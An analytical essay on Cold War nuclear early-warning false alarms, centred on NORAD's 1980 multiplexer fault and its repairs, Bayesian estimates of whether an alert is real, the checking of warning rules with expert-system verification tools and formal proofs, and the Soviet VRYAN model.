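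The next day's test, which involved an infrared warning satellite, had more elaborate precautions. All participants had 72 hours' notice, lights in the NORAD command post showed that a test was in progress, and an open voice line connected the users. The test data still went out as real because an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Staff attributed the mistake to that operator, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that somebody at Buckley, a base in Colorado, had sent Australia the wrong order.

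The advance notice and the open line helped everyone recognise the error quickly, but they did not keep test data off the live system. Brown's rule likewise made a false warning easier to identify but did not remove the connection that could let one through.

### June 1980: a warning of zero missiles

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, including the fields for the number of missiles, which normally held zeros.

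The messages came from a multiplexer, a small computer that formatted the results of NORAD's analysis for transmission. One of its chips, a type 74175, began to fail intermittently, and some of the zeros were replaced with 2s. A count of 000 could become 002 or 200. In common binary codes, a single wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. The errors were random, so the affected fields and command posts kept changing. No program checked the outgoing numbers against the data from NORAD's main computers.

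The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars in the north. Nobody took action, but NORAD began to investigate.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Brown put the new number at 200 in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum to Carter. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had seen nothing because NORAD's own display received data that did not pass through the multiplexer. But within two minutes of the first false display, SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon also received false numbers, first 200 missiles and then 220 intercontinental missiles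 that had supposedly already landed.

The officers at all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as his way of ending the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggered other preparations. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

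The best-known story about the false warning of November 1979 may instead describe the one on 3 June 1980. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. But the hour fits 3 June better, and Odom listened in on the Pentagon's conference call that night. The June fault, which inserted 2s into the missile counts, could also have produced the figure of 2,200.

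### The fault returns during a test

NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it recurred, then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, while the Pentagon and the alternate post in Maryland received other numbers. The new program failed to stop any of these false numbers, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

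This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO is probably mistaken in listing a threat assessment conference for 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), from the same day, places the alarm below that level, and Brown mentions only a missile display conference.

The attempt to diagnose one false warning caused another because, much as in November, NORAD had only the live system to experiment on. Afterwards it moved its warning messages to a backup computer with different hardware and software, even though this meant losing some displays that its staff used for detailed attack assessment.

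Engineers from Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, concluded that the chip had caused the June alarms. They had found tarnish on its pins, but they and three other laboratories ruled this out as a factor. The chip then could not be made to fail again. Brown reported this to Carter in July, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation point. A task force of outside computer experts also thought the chip was the most likely cause, but was not completely certain. In January 2025, the government released one progress report on the task force's work, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), but still withheld the preliminary findings.

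The evidence still points strongly to the multiplexer. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), written for NORAD, noted that all three false warnings had occurred in the same computer configuration, and none appeared on NORAD's own display, which bypassed the multiplexer. The evidence that the particular chip was at fault is weaker, and nobody seems to have explained what was physically wrong with it.

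### How officers recognised the errors

According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts dismissed the warnings of 3 June because the sensors had not detected any missiles, the numbers on the displays did not follow the sequence a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving significantly different indications, as if each were under a separate attack.

In November, only the lack of sensor detections would have done much to help officers recognise the warning as false, because the simulated attack looked realistic enough to worry NORAD's staff and appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. The June fault was easier to recognise because it was random. Officers would have had much less reason for doubt if the chip had inserted the same digit in the same field at every command post.

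SAC also could not check all the sensors directly, because the northern early-warning radars reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by those radars, its officers could look for a matching satellite report, but they had to ask NORAD what the radars had actually detected.

### Matching the repairs to the causes

GAO concluded that faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages caused the alarms. Most of the repairs addressed one of these weaknesses rather than the chip.

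| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| Programmers tested software on the live warning system | A $16 million test facility in Colorado Springs, separate from Cheyenne Mountain |
| No program compared outgoing messages with their source data | Programs that trace each message through every stage of its preparation, plus error-detecting codes |
| NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever a real warning goes out |
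| Line checks used the format of an attack warning | Standard communications test messages |
| SAC's duty officer alerted crews upon any indication of attack | Under most conditions, a comparison with direct sensor data first |

The off-site facility in Colorado Springs, which began work in September 1980, was a functional copy of the 427M system. GAO thought that false alerts like the one in November 1979 should not recur, because programmers no longer tested on the live system. But the facility would not have prevented the two failures of March 1980. The error on 5 March arose in the radar's own computer. The test on 6 March involved a real ground station and the links between real command posts, and a copy of 427M could not replace a test of that kind.

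The new line-check format was probably the most effective repair for the June fault, because line-check messages no longer contained missile counts. If the same chip inserted 2s into one of these messages, the message would not report any missiles. Real warnings would still contain counts, however, and a fault could still change them.

The other software repairs addressed that remaining risk. One of them, a cyclic redundancy check, calculates a short code from the contents of a message and attaches it before transmission. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The check catches only changes made after the first calculation. If a fault alters a number earlier, the code will match the wrong number, so it was important that NORAD also traced each message back to its original input.

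The change at SAC could prevent an unnecessary response to a false display, but not the false display itself. Under the new rule, according to Budura, SAC would ready its aircraft only after NORAD had reported enough confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors. This would have kept the crews in their barracks on both days in June. In a real attack from submarines, however, the wait could delay the bombers' escape.

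The Pentagon also set up a permanent secure telephone connection between the command posts. Brzezinski described the connection in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), a summary he sent Carter soon after the first June alarm. The connection may be one reason the second alarm ended sooner.

While searching for the fault, technicians checked more than 400 circuits, with over 3,000 wires, and had to correct errors in both the wiring and the documentation. These errors mean that NORAD's engineers had been relying on some diagrams or records that did not match the equipment, but Hart and Goldwater do not connect them with the false warnings.

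### What was still wrong in 1985

Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony did not give the number or causes of these events, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the old faults had returned.

He also reported that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently, so the same input could produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, and five years later about half the differences remained. In June 1980, disagreement between the command posts had been a sign of a fault, but officers can rely on that sign only if working computers agree with one another. According to The IT Law Wiki, GAO found in June 1986 that the problem persisted.

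Some weaknesses were closer to being fixed. NORAD had added equipment that could bypass the whole 427M system if its communications segment failed. When commercial power failed, backup power usually took five or six minutes to come on, and an uninterruptible power supply to cover that gap was due in November 1985. But the system's parts were becoming obsolete and harder to maintain, and its software was very difficult to change because its functions were not kept separate. This was a serious handicap because the system's safeguards now depended partly on new software.

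The Pentagon told Congress in 1982 that it would replace the computers by 1987. By the time of Bowsher's testimony, the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1994) reported that the modernisation was eight years behind schedule and $792 million over budget, and that incompatibilities between major subsystems could prevent the new system from ever becoming fully operational.

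## How often do false alarms occur, and what does one alarm prove?

In 1979, American officers held 1,622 missile display conferences, and none of them concerned an actual attack. Hart and Goldwater divide the total into 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, officers held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. These official counts measure how often officers conferred, not how often the equipment erred.

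### What the counts include

A routine conference was often a sign that the system was working. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the Pentagon's command center started a missile display conference when NORAD's sensors detected a launch. A Soviet test could therefore add to the total even though the sensors had reported it correctly. Marsh writes that this happened even when NORAD's intelligence staff knew a test was coming. Officers also held routine conferences when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor, because the change might produce unusual readings.

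The count of 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months excludes errors that arose inside the computers or communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen told the two senators that such errors might put false information on the lines two or three times a year. They were estimating, because nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980.

Marsh published a longer series, which she took from an Air Force letter of February 1984.

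| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The number of conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributes the rise to the Air Force adding more sensitive sensors, which operators had to calibrate and test, to the Soviet Union testing more missiles, and to the Joint Chiefs changing the criteria for calling a conference. She does not say how much each change contributed, so the conference counts cannot show whether the equipment was becoming more or less reliable.

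Marsh treats all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and writes that in each case the sensor site had no launch on its display. This cannot be right for at least two. In October 1979 the radar itself generated the false report, and in March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired missiles, from a site where Odom considered launches "not unusual". But the table supports the view that GAO was mistaken about 6 June, because the alarms of 15 March and 3 June account for both threat assessment conferences in 1980.

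The zeros after 1980 also don't show that computer faults stopped. According to Marsh, by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, and might never call a threat assessment conference. A computer fault like the one in June 1980 could therefore have occurred in 1982 without adding to the last column.

Some writers count 20,784 false indications of attack between 1977 and 1984. That total must include routine conferences, because there were only 999 conferences on possible threats in the first seven of those eight years.

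The Air Force does not seem to have published later annual counts. Thirty years later, Barrett and colleagues still had to use the figures for 1977 to 1983. They assumed the rates had not changed much, then tested how their results would change if the true rates were lower.

### The chance that one alarm is real

How much an alarm proves depends on how often alarms occur without an attack, and on how likely an attack was in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. The probability of an attack, given a warning, equals the probability that an attack occurs and causes a warning, divided by the probability of a warning from any cause. If A stands for an attack, W for a warning, and the vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

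P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

When alerts arrive at a steady rate, the chance that a given alert is real is the number of real alerts a year divided by the total number of alerts a year. Suppose there are 78 false alerts a year, as in 1979, an attack would come on average once in 1,000 years, and the sensors would detect every attack. The chance that a given alert is real is then 0.001 / 78.001, or about 1 in 78,000. The attack rate is invented, and there is no record of past attacks from which to measure it. But even with an attack once in 100 years, the chance would be only about 1 in 7,800.

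The answer also depends on which alarms one counts. Six threat assessment conferences took place in seven years, or about 0.86 a year. If every real attack also led to such a conference, the chance that any given conference concerned a real attack would be about 1 in 860. An alarm that reaches this level is about 90 times as likely to be real as the average alert, but it is still almost certainly false.

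These figures assume that officers know nothing else about the alert. They could account for further evidence by multiplying the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a false alert. Suppose that a certain kind of radar track appears in practically every attack but in only one false alert in 10,000. Finding it would raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 78,000 to about 1 in 9. In 1983, the evidence made an attack seem less likely to Petrov, because he thought a report of so few missiles was more likely to come from a faulty system than from an American first strike.

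A crisis raises the probability of an attack before any alert arrives. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day rises to 1 in 1,000, while false alerts continue at the 1979 rate of about one every five days. An alert on that day has about a 1 in 215 chance of being real. It is still very probably false, but it is about 360 times as likely to be real as the same alert in quiet times.

### Two sensors at once

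Requiring two sensors to agree removes most false alarms if the sensors err independently. Suppose each of two sensors produces 78 false alerts a year, each lasting five minutes. Two alerts overlap if the second sensor's alert begins less than five minutes before or after the first's, a window of ten minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 78 × 78 × 10 / 525,600, or about 0.12 a year, which is one every eight or nine years.

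If both sensors would detect every attack, and attacks still come once in 1,000 years, an overlapping pair of alerts has about a 1 in 117 chance of being real. That is much higher than 1 in 78,000, but the pair is still far more likely to be false. In practice, the two alerts would also have to roughly match on where the missile came from and where it was going, which would rule out many accidental overlaps.

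The result depends heavily on the number of alerts, because the formula multiplies one source's rate by the other's. At the 1983 figure of 255 alerts a year from each source, overlaps would occur about 1.2 times a year. The length of an alert matters less. Barrett and colleagues estimate in their appendix that an alarm takes between one and six minutes to resolve on average, most likely three and a half. If every alert lasted three and a half minutes, the original 78 alerts a year would produce about 0.08 overlaps.

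Marsh did a similar calculation and found a much lower risk. She counted only the alarms that led to threat assessment conferences, which she put at one a year for all sensors combined. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and she allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, so a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 / 525,600, or about 0.00005, so she estimated an average wait of at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, with a window of nine minutes, she got 58,400 years.

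Almost all of the difference between nine and 19,467 years comes from which alarms are counted. Marsh's choice is reasonable if officers can dismiss nearly all the lesser alerts before a second sensor reports. But she counted too few alarms to estimate well how often serious false alarms occur in the long run, and she had no data on how often they coincide.

### When the errors are not independent

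Both calculations assume that a false alert on one sensor does not make a false alert on the other more likely. If this is wrong, even a few alerts with a shared cause can outnumber the joint alerts that occur by chance. For example, if just 1 percent of the first source's 78 alerts have a cause that also sets off the second source, that adds 0.78 joint alerts a year to the 0.12 that occur by chance. The total rises nearly eightfold, and the chance that a joint alert is real falls from 1 in 117 to about 1 in 900.

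A single cause can affect several sensors at once, as the solar flare of 1967 did when it disrupted three radars. Computer faults can also come in clusters. The same multiplexer probably caused all three of SAC's false warnings in May and June 1980, and anyone who treated them as independent would have thought three warnings so close together extremely unlikely.

Two sensors can also agree because both have correctly detected a missile that is not part of an attack. A satellite and a radar might both have tracked the Soviet training launch of March 1980 accurately. Their agreement would have confirmed that there was a missile, but the officers needed to know where it would land and why the Soviet Union had fired it.

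If NORAD followed the formula Blair described, an alert from either sensor would be enough for high confidence in a crisis. With the same invented rates, the number of false alerts that could meet the test would rise from 0.12 a year to 156, or about 13 in a 30-day crisis. Officers would dismiss most of these within minutes, so the danger would come from the few they could not resolve in time.

Barrett and colleagues include this danger in their model by treating an unresolved alert during a crisis as a serious sign of attack. They assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alert is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average resolution time. If y is 3.5 minutes, about 1.4 percent of alerts remain unresolved after 15 minutes, compared with 42 percent after three. At 78 alerts a year, about six would occur during a 30-day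 crisis. The expected number still unresolved when time ran out would be about 0.09 if leaders had 15 minutes to decide, but 2.7 if they had only three, as they might for missiles from a nearby submarine. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch also depends on what leaders would do, so these figures are not estimates of it.

### When a warning is worth giving

An alarm that is almost certainly false can still justify a precaution. A simple rule is to act when the probability of an attack exceeds the loss caused by the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the first loss is one hundred-thousandth of the second, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 100,000. The average alert in the earlier example, at 1 in 78,000, would just pass that threshold, but it would fall far short of justifying a retaliatory launch. The same reasoning lay behind SAC's old practice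 of sending crews to their bombers on slight evidence, although a full accounting would have to include the risk that the other side noticed and became alarmed.

That rule treats the decision as a single choice at a single moment. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, added the option of waiting. Their model is for an intelligence analyst who must decide when to warn a senior official, and it has four parts:

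- A description of the adversary's possible intentions and capabilities, with a starting probability for each.
- An inference step, which uses each new signal to update the probabilities of what the adversary is doing now.
- A forecast of how soon the crisis could turn into an attack.
- A comparison of costs, which covers the alert itself, the loss if the warning comes too late, and the time that a response needs.

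The analyst calculates the expected loss from issuing each type of alert now or at each later time. If issuing an alert now has the lowest expected loss, she issues it. Otherwise she waits for the next signal and recalculates. In this model, when a response takes two days, a 1 percent chance of attack may justify waiting if the attack is at least a week away, but issuing a warning if it could come in two days. A fixed threshold would lead to the same decision in both cases.

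The model treats sources that depend on one another as a single source with shared credibility. If a new report makes that source look unreliable, the model also gives less weight to that source's earlier reports. Applied to NORAD, the model would count two displays fed by the same faulty multiplexer as one source.

Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. Their imaginary analyst follows Japan's aircraft carriers across a map of the Pacific in half-day steps, and her only signal is that the carriers' radios have gone silent. Silence was more likely in some places than in others, so it carried information. It also might have meant that the American listening stations were not working, and the model allows for that. (NORAD's reported practice of counting an unexplained outage in a crisis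 as a sign of attack left out this comparison between innocent and hostile explanations.)

The analyst initially thinks an attack on Manila Bay is about nine times as likely as one on Oahu. Yet the model recommends a warning for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability of an attack there is still too low to register on Blum and Paté-Cornell's graph. Even by 6 December, the probability of an attack within a week has reached only 2.5 percent. The model recommends the warning so early because they set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 100,000 times the cost of an alert.

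This demonstrates the method but is not evidence that it would have worked in 1941. The paper reports finding no record of how American commanders weighed these costs, and its numbers were chosen in hindsight. It states that the result depends strongly on such choices. The model also cannot detect that its starting probabilities are wrong, which is why it kept rating Manila Bay as the more likely target.

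The model also assumes that the crisis will eventually end in an attack, which makes it hard to apply to missile warning in peacetime. In the authors' words, "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That assumption was defensible for late 1941, when American commanders considered war with Japan inevitable. At NORAD, practically every alert was about an attack that never came, so a model for its officers would have to include the possibility that there would never be one.

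The Pearl Harbor example also needed about 14,000 probabilities and other values, most of which came from simple formulas. An analyst with days to work can revise some of them as the crisis develops, but a missile warning crew has only minutes. Somebody would have to set nearly all of the values in advance, and only for the kinds of attack that planners had already imagined.

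## How can the rules themselves be checked?

Static checking can find some errors in a set of rules without running the software. For example, if one rule calls for high confidence and another calls for low confidence in the same situation, a program can find the contradiction by comparing their conditions. No static check of real early-warning rules appears to be public, so the evidence comes from medical, industrial and space systems. Checking whether consistent rules are also the right ones is harder, and the best evidence on that comes from a declassified American report on a Soviet warning program and from East German intelligence files.

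### A table for a cancer clinic

In 1982, researchers at Stanford University described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in drug trials. According to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work, it was probably the first tool of its kind. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, define the four problems it looked for:

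- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a conclusion, and no rule supplies one.

The program first grouped the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. For each group, it listed every input the rules used and made a table of every possible combination of those inputs. It then added the rules that applied to each combination and their results. The table showed any conflicts, redundancies and gaps.

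In one example, the rules for the drug cytoxan used three inputs: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, the treatment cycle number, and whether this was the first cycle after significant radiation. The cycle number could be any whole number, but the rules mentioned only 1, so the program needed only the values "1" and "other". That left eight combinations of inputs. The program found a redundant pair of rules, a conflicting pair, and two combinations with no rule.

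The same grouping works for measurements. US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction grades coverage as red, yellow or green, so a checker needs only three bands, which meet without a gap or an overlap. If the drafter had written "red up to 25 percent" instead of "below 25 percent", a system with exactly 25 percent coverage would have been both red and yellow.

Of the three inconsistencies, only conflict is certain to be an error, though an apparent conflict can be harmless if one of the rules is a default that applies only when all the others fail. A missing rule may concern a situation that cannot exist, such as a pregnant man. Suwa and colleagues therefore wanted the program to show its findings to an expert, who would decide which were real problems. The program found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found arose because somebody had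 given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table.

### Eighteen cases

An invented set of early-warning rules shows what such a checker would find. A satellite and a radar each report "detect", "none" or "outage", and political tension is either low or high. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. Five rules set the level of confidence that an attack is under way:

- R1: If both sensors detect, confidence is high.
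- R2: If the satellite detects and the radar reports none, confidence is low.
- R3: If the satellite reports none and the radar detects, confidence is low.
- R4: If the satellite detects and tension is high, confidence is high.
- R5: If both sensors detect and tension is high, confidence is high.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself. The table shows what they do together.

| Satellite | Radar | Low tension | High tension |
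|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect | High (R1) | High (R1, R4, R5) |
| Detect | None | Low (R2) | Conflict: low (R2), high (R4) |
| Detect | Outage | No rule | High (R4) |
| None | Detect | Low (R3) | Low (R3) |
| None | None | No rule | No rule |
| None | Outage | No rule | No rule |
| Outage | Detect | No rule | No rule |
| Outage | None | No rule | No rule |
| Outage | Outage | No rule | No rule |

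R2 and R4 conflict in one case, when the satellite detects a launch during a crisis and a working radar does not. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, the answer depends on the order of the rules. A programmer who moved R4 above R2 would change the confidence from low to high without editing either rule.

The rules can be repaired in two simple ways. Limiting R2 to times of low tension makes the answer high, while stopping R4 from applying when the radar reports none makes it low. A checker would accept either repair, although they give opposite answers in the case that matters most. The two-out-of-three rule that Blair described supports the first, and a strict requirement for dual phenomenology supports the second.

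R1 and R4 each subsume R5, so deleting R5 would not change any result. Keeping it is harmless unless the other rules are revised. If officials later changed the result of R1 and R4 but forgot R5, it would still give the old result, which would conflict with the new one.

Eleven cases have no rule. In two of them, both sensors are working and report nothing, so there is no warning to grade and the designers could reasonably omit a rule. The other nine involve an outage. The designers considered sensors that disagree but gave little thought to sensors that break down. In those nine cases the software will still do something nobody chose, perhaps showing nothing or keeping the last value on the screen.

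In a crisis, the rules allow high confidence from a satellite detection alone but never from a radar detection alone. The checker would also miss this difference, because it is neither a conflict nor a gap. It may be a deliberate judgement about the two sensors or an oversight, and only somebody who knows the sensors could tell which.

### Errors in chains of rules

In larger systems, one rule's conclusion is often another rule's condition, and errors in the chain can be hard to see. The aerospace company Lockheed built a checker called CHECK for such systems. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) explain in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* that it also looked for circular chains, dead-end conditions and unreachable conclusions.

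Rules are circular when a chain of them leads back to its starting point. Suppose one rule raises the alert level whenever tension is high, and another sets tension to high whenever the alert level is raised. After a single scare, the two rules would keep triggering each other. A rule is unreachable when its conditions can never hold. For example, a rule that applies when a satellite reports "jammed" will never be used if the satellite's software can only report "detect", "none" or "outage". The rule may be sensible, so reviewers who read it may believe that the system can handle jamming.

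A later Lockheed tool, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), could also use facts about the subject matter. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, gives the example of one rule that concludes an object is a submarine and another that concludes it is not a ship. A checker can detect the conflict only if it has the fact that submarines are ships. Developers could also declare that two words meant the same thing, which would be useful in a project like NORAD's 427M, where eight contractors may have used different names for the same signal.

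When EVA found facts that would make two rules conflict, it was meant to prompt the developer to say whether those facts could ever occur together. If the developer said no, EVA would store that answer as a constraint. This avoids many pointless warnings, but the check then depends on what the developer can imagine. The designers of the Thule radar, for example, would presumably have said that a strong echo from 240,000 miles away was impossible.

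Preece describes a similar limit in his own tool, COVER. To avoid proposing thousands of meaningless rules, COVER checks only combinations of inputs that existing rules connect. If no rule connects two inputs, it may fail to detect that one should. He regards this as a fundamental limit of all such programs, because they examine the text of the rules and contain no knowledge of the world. Thule's rules did not include the Moon's position as an input, so a checker working on them would not have tested for it.

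### When the table is too big

Every new input multiplies the size of the table. With 20 sensors instead of two, the example would have 2 × 3²⁰ cases, or about 7 billion. With 30, it would have about 410 trillion, and a computer that checked a million cases a second would need 13 years to check them all.

One way to avoid the full table is to record only the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. KB-Reducer, a tool from AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked through the rules in order and built these sets. The set for R4 is "satellite detects, tension high", whatever the radar reports. Two opposed conclusions conflict if a set for one can be true at the same time as a set for the other. According to Preece, KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computer time to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets.

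In the worst case there are 3ⁿ sets for n inputs, because each set can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out. For 25 inputs that is about 850 billion. Reaching the worst case would take rules that distinguish between all those combinations, and nobody writes that many by hand. By the time Preece wrote, Boeing had adopted the tool and checked seven of its systems, none of which came near the worst case.

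Modern logic solvers go further. To test R2 against R4, one asks the solver for any values that satisfy both sets of conditions:

(satellite = detect) and (radar = none) and (satellite = detect) and (tension = high)

The solver returns the one conflicting case. To find gaps, a tester asks it for values that satisfy none of the five rules, excludes the case it returns, and asks again. The solver does not have to try the cases one by one. Once it has set the satellite to "none", for instance, it can rule out R1, R2, R4 and R5 together. If it reports that no solution exists, this proves it for every case. Solvers can still take exponential time on the hardest problems, though practical rule sets are often much easier.

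### How many faults do checkers find?

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, tested three tools on a 207-rule expert system that monitored satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. The tools were a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a program that ran test cases. Different people made three faulty copies of the system, each with about 25 plausible errors, such as a missing rule or a wrong number.

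Together the three tools found at least 61 percent of the faults in each copy, and each found some that the other two missed. Consistency checking took the least labour. Its results took about two hours to review for each copy, compared with two days for the test cases. The completeness checker was good at detecting deleted rules. But all three tools had difficulty detecting wrong numbers. For example, a threshold of 2.5 where the designer meant 1.5 causes no conflict and leaves no gap for the checkers to find. This is a serious weakness for early warning, where a single number may decide whether an infrared signal counts as a missile.

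The 61 percent figure probably overstates how well the tools work. Preece and colleagues had no access to the battery experts, so they used the original, working version instead. When a checker flagged something in a faulty copy, they could look for the same thing in the original and dismiss it if it was there. Developers of a new system have no correct version to compare with.

### Rules that carry weights

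ONCOCIN's table worked because every input had one definite value. Many expert systems instead attach numbers to their conclusions. MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used numbers called certainty factors. When two factors, a and b, supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them using the formula a + b(1 − a).

Suppose R1, R4 and R5 each support high confidence with a factor of 0.7. When both sensors detect a launch in a crisis, all three rules apply. R1 and R4 together give 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91, and R5 raises this to 0.973, even though R1 and R4 already use all the evidence in R5. This redundancy was merely untidy in the earlier version, but now it makes an attack look more certain. Suwa and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting. However, a checker cannot determine whether it is a mistake because, as they also note, an expert may deliberately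 write a narrower rule to give a special case a little extra weight.

Conflicts also become harder to see. If R2 counts against an attack as strongly as R4 counts for it, the two cancel and leave a certainty factor of 0, the same value as when no rule applies. EVA's designers tried to restore the check by flagging contradictory results, such as "risk is high" with 80 percent certainty and "risk is low" with 90 percent, but someone must still decide how much contradiction to allow.

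### Proving things about the software

A rule can be correct while the program that applies it is faulty. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. In the early 1990s, researchers who tried to prove properties of rule-based programs mostly succeeded only on toy problems, such as tic-tac-toe and packing groceries into bags. Preece reports that even these proofs took a great deal of effort, and that the formal specifications they required were hard to obtain.

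Proofs of correctness have had more success with ordinary software, but they take a lot of labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, from 2005, among the first big successes. CompCert is a realistic compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation is correct. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

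In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs far cheaper. A language model's invalid proofs do no harm, because a small, trustworthy program called a proof checker rejects them and the model has to try again.

A proof covers only the stated property. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, but a proof can also establish much less. Suppose engineers proved that a warning program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof would not cover larger inputs or wrong answers, such as classifying sunlight on a cloud as a missile. It would still be useful, because a malformed message within that size could not bring down the display through a memory error.

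Such proofs also assume that the hardware works. In June 1980, NORAD's software put zeros in the messages, and a failing chip apparently changed them afterwards. Even a correct proof about the software would not have prevented the false alarm.

A more ambitious specification might require every outgoing missile count to match the count in the main computers. Engineers could prove that about the code, if somebody thought to ask for it. They could not prove that the system reports a launch only when there is one, because a program has access to sensor readings and not to the missile. (Proofs about neural networks face further obstacles.)

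### VRYAN: forty thousand weights and one premise

The Soviet program VRYAN shows that consistency among rules guarantees little. The name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It was meant to warn, perhaps months ahead, that the United States might be tempted to attack, and it did not process radar or satellite signals. The fullest public description is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the US government released, with cuts, in 2015.

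VRYAN's database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not have the list, but reported that the elements came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

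The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts considered a Soviet score of 70 a comfortable margin, 60 safe, and anything below 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Board's account does not give a meaning for scores between 40 and 60, the sort of gap the Stanford checker would have flagged.

If the KGB had filled that gap and all 40,000 figures had been accurate, the model would have been complete and consistent. Its value as a warning would still have depended on the premise that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. No check of the rules or the arithmetic can test that premise. Under it, a bad harvest or a stagnating economy in the Soviet Union counts as a step toward an American attack, even if nothing has changed in Washington.

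The choice of factors is also doubtful. Industrial strength mattered in the Second World War because the war lasted for years, whereas a nuclear exchange might be over in a day. American simulations that approximated VRYAN suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took this as a sign of great vulnerability, but an American president considering a first strike would still have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in return.

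### Watching for signs of war

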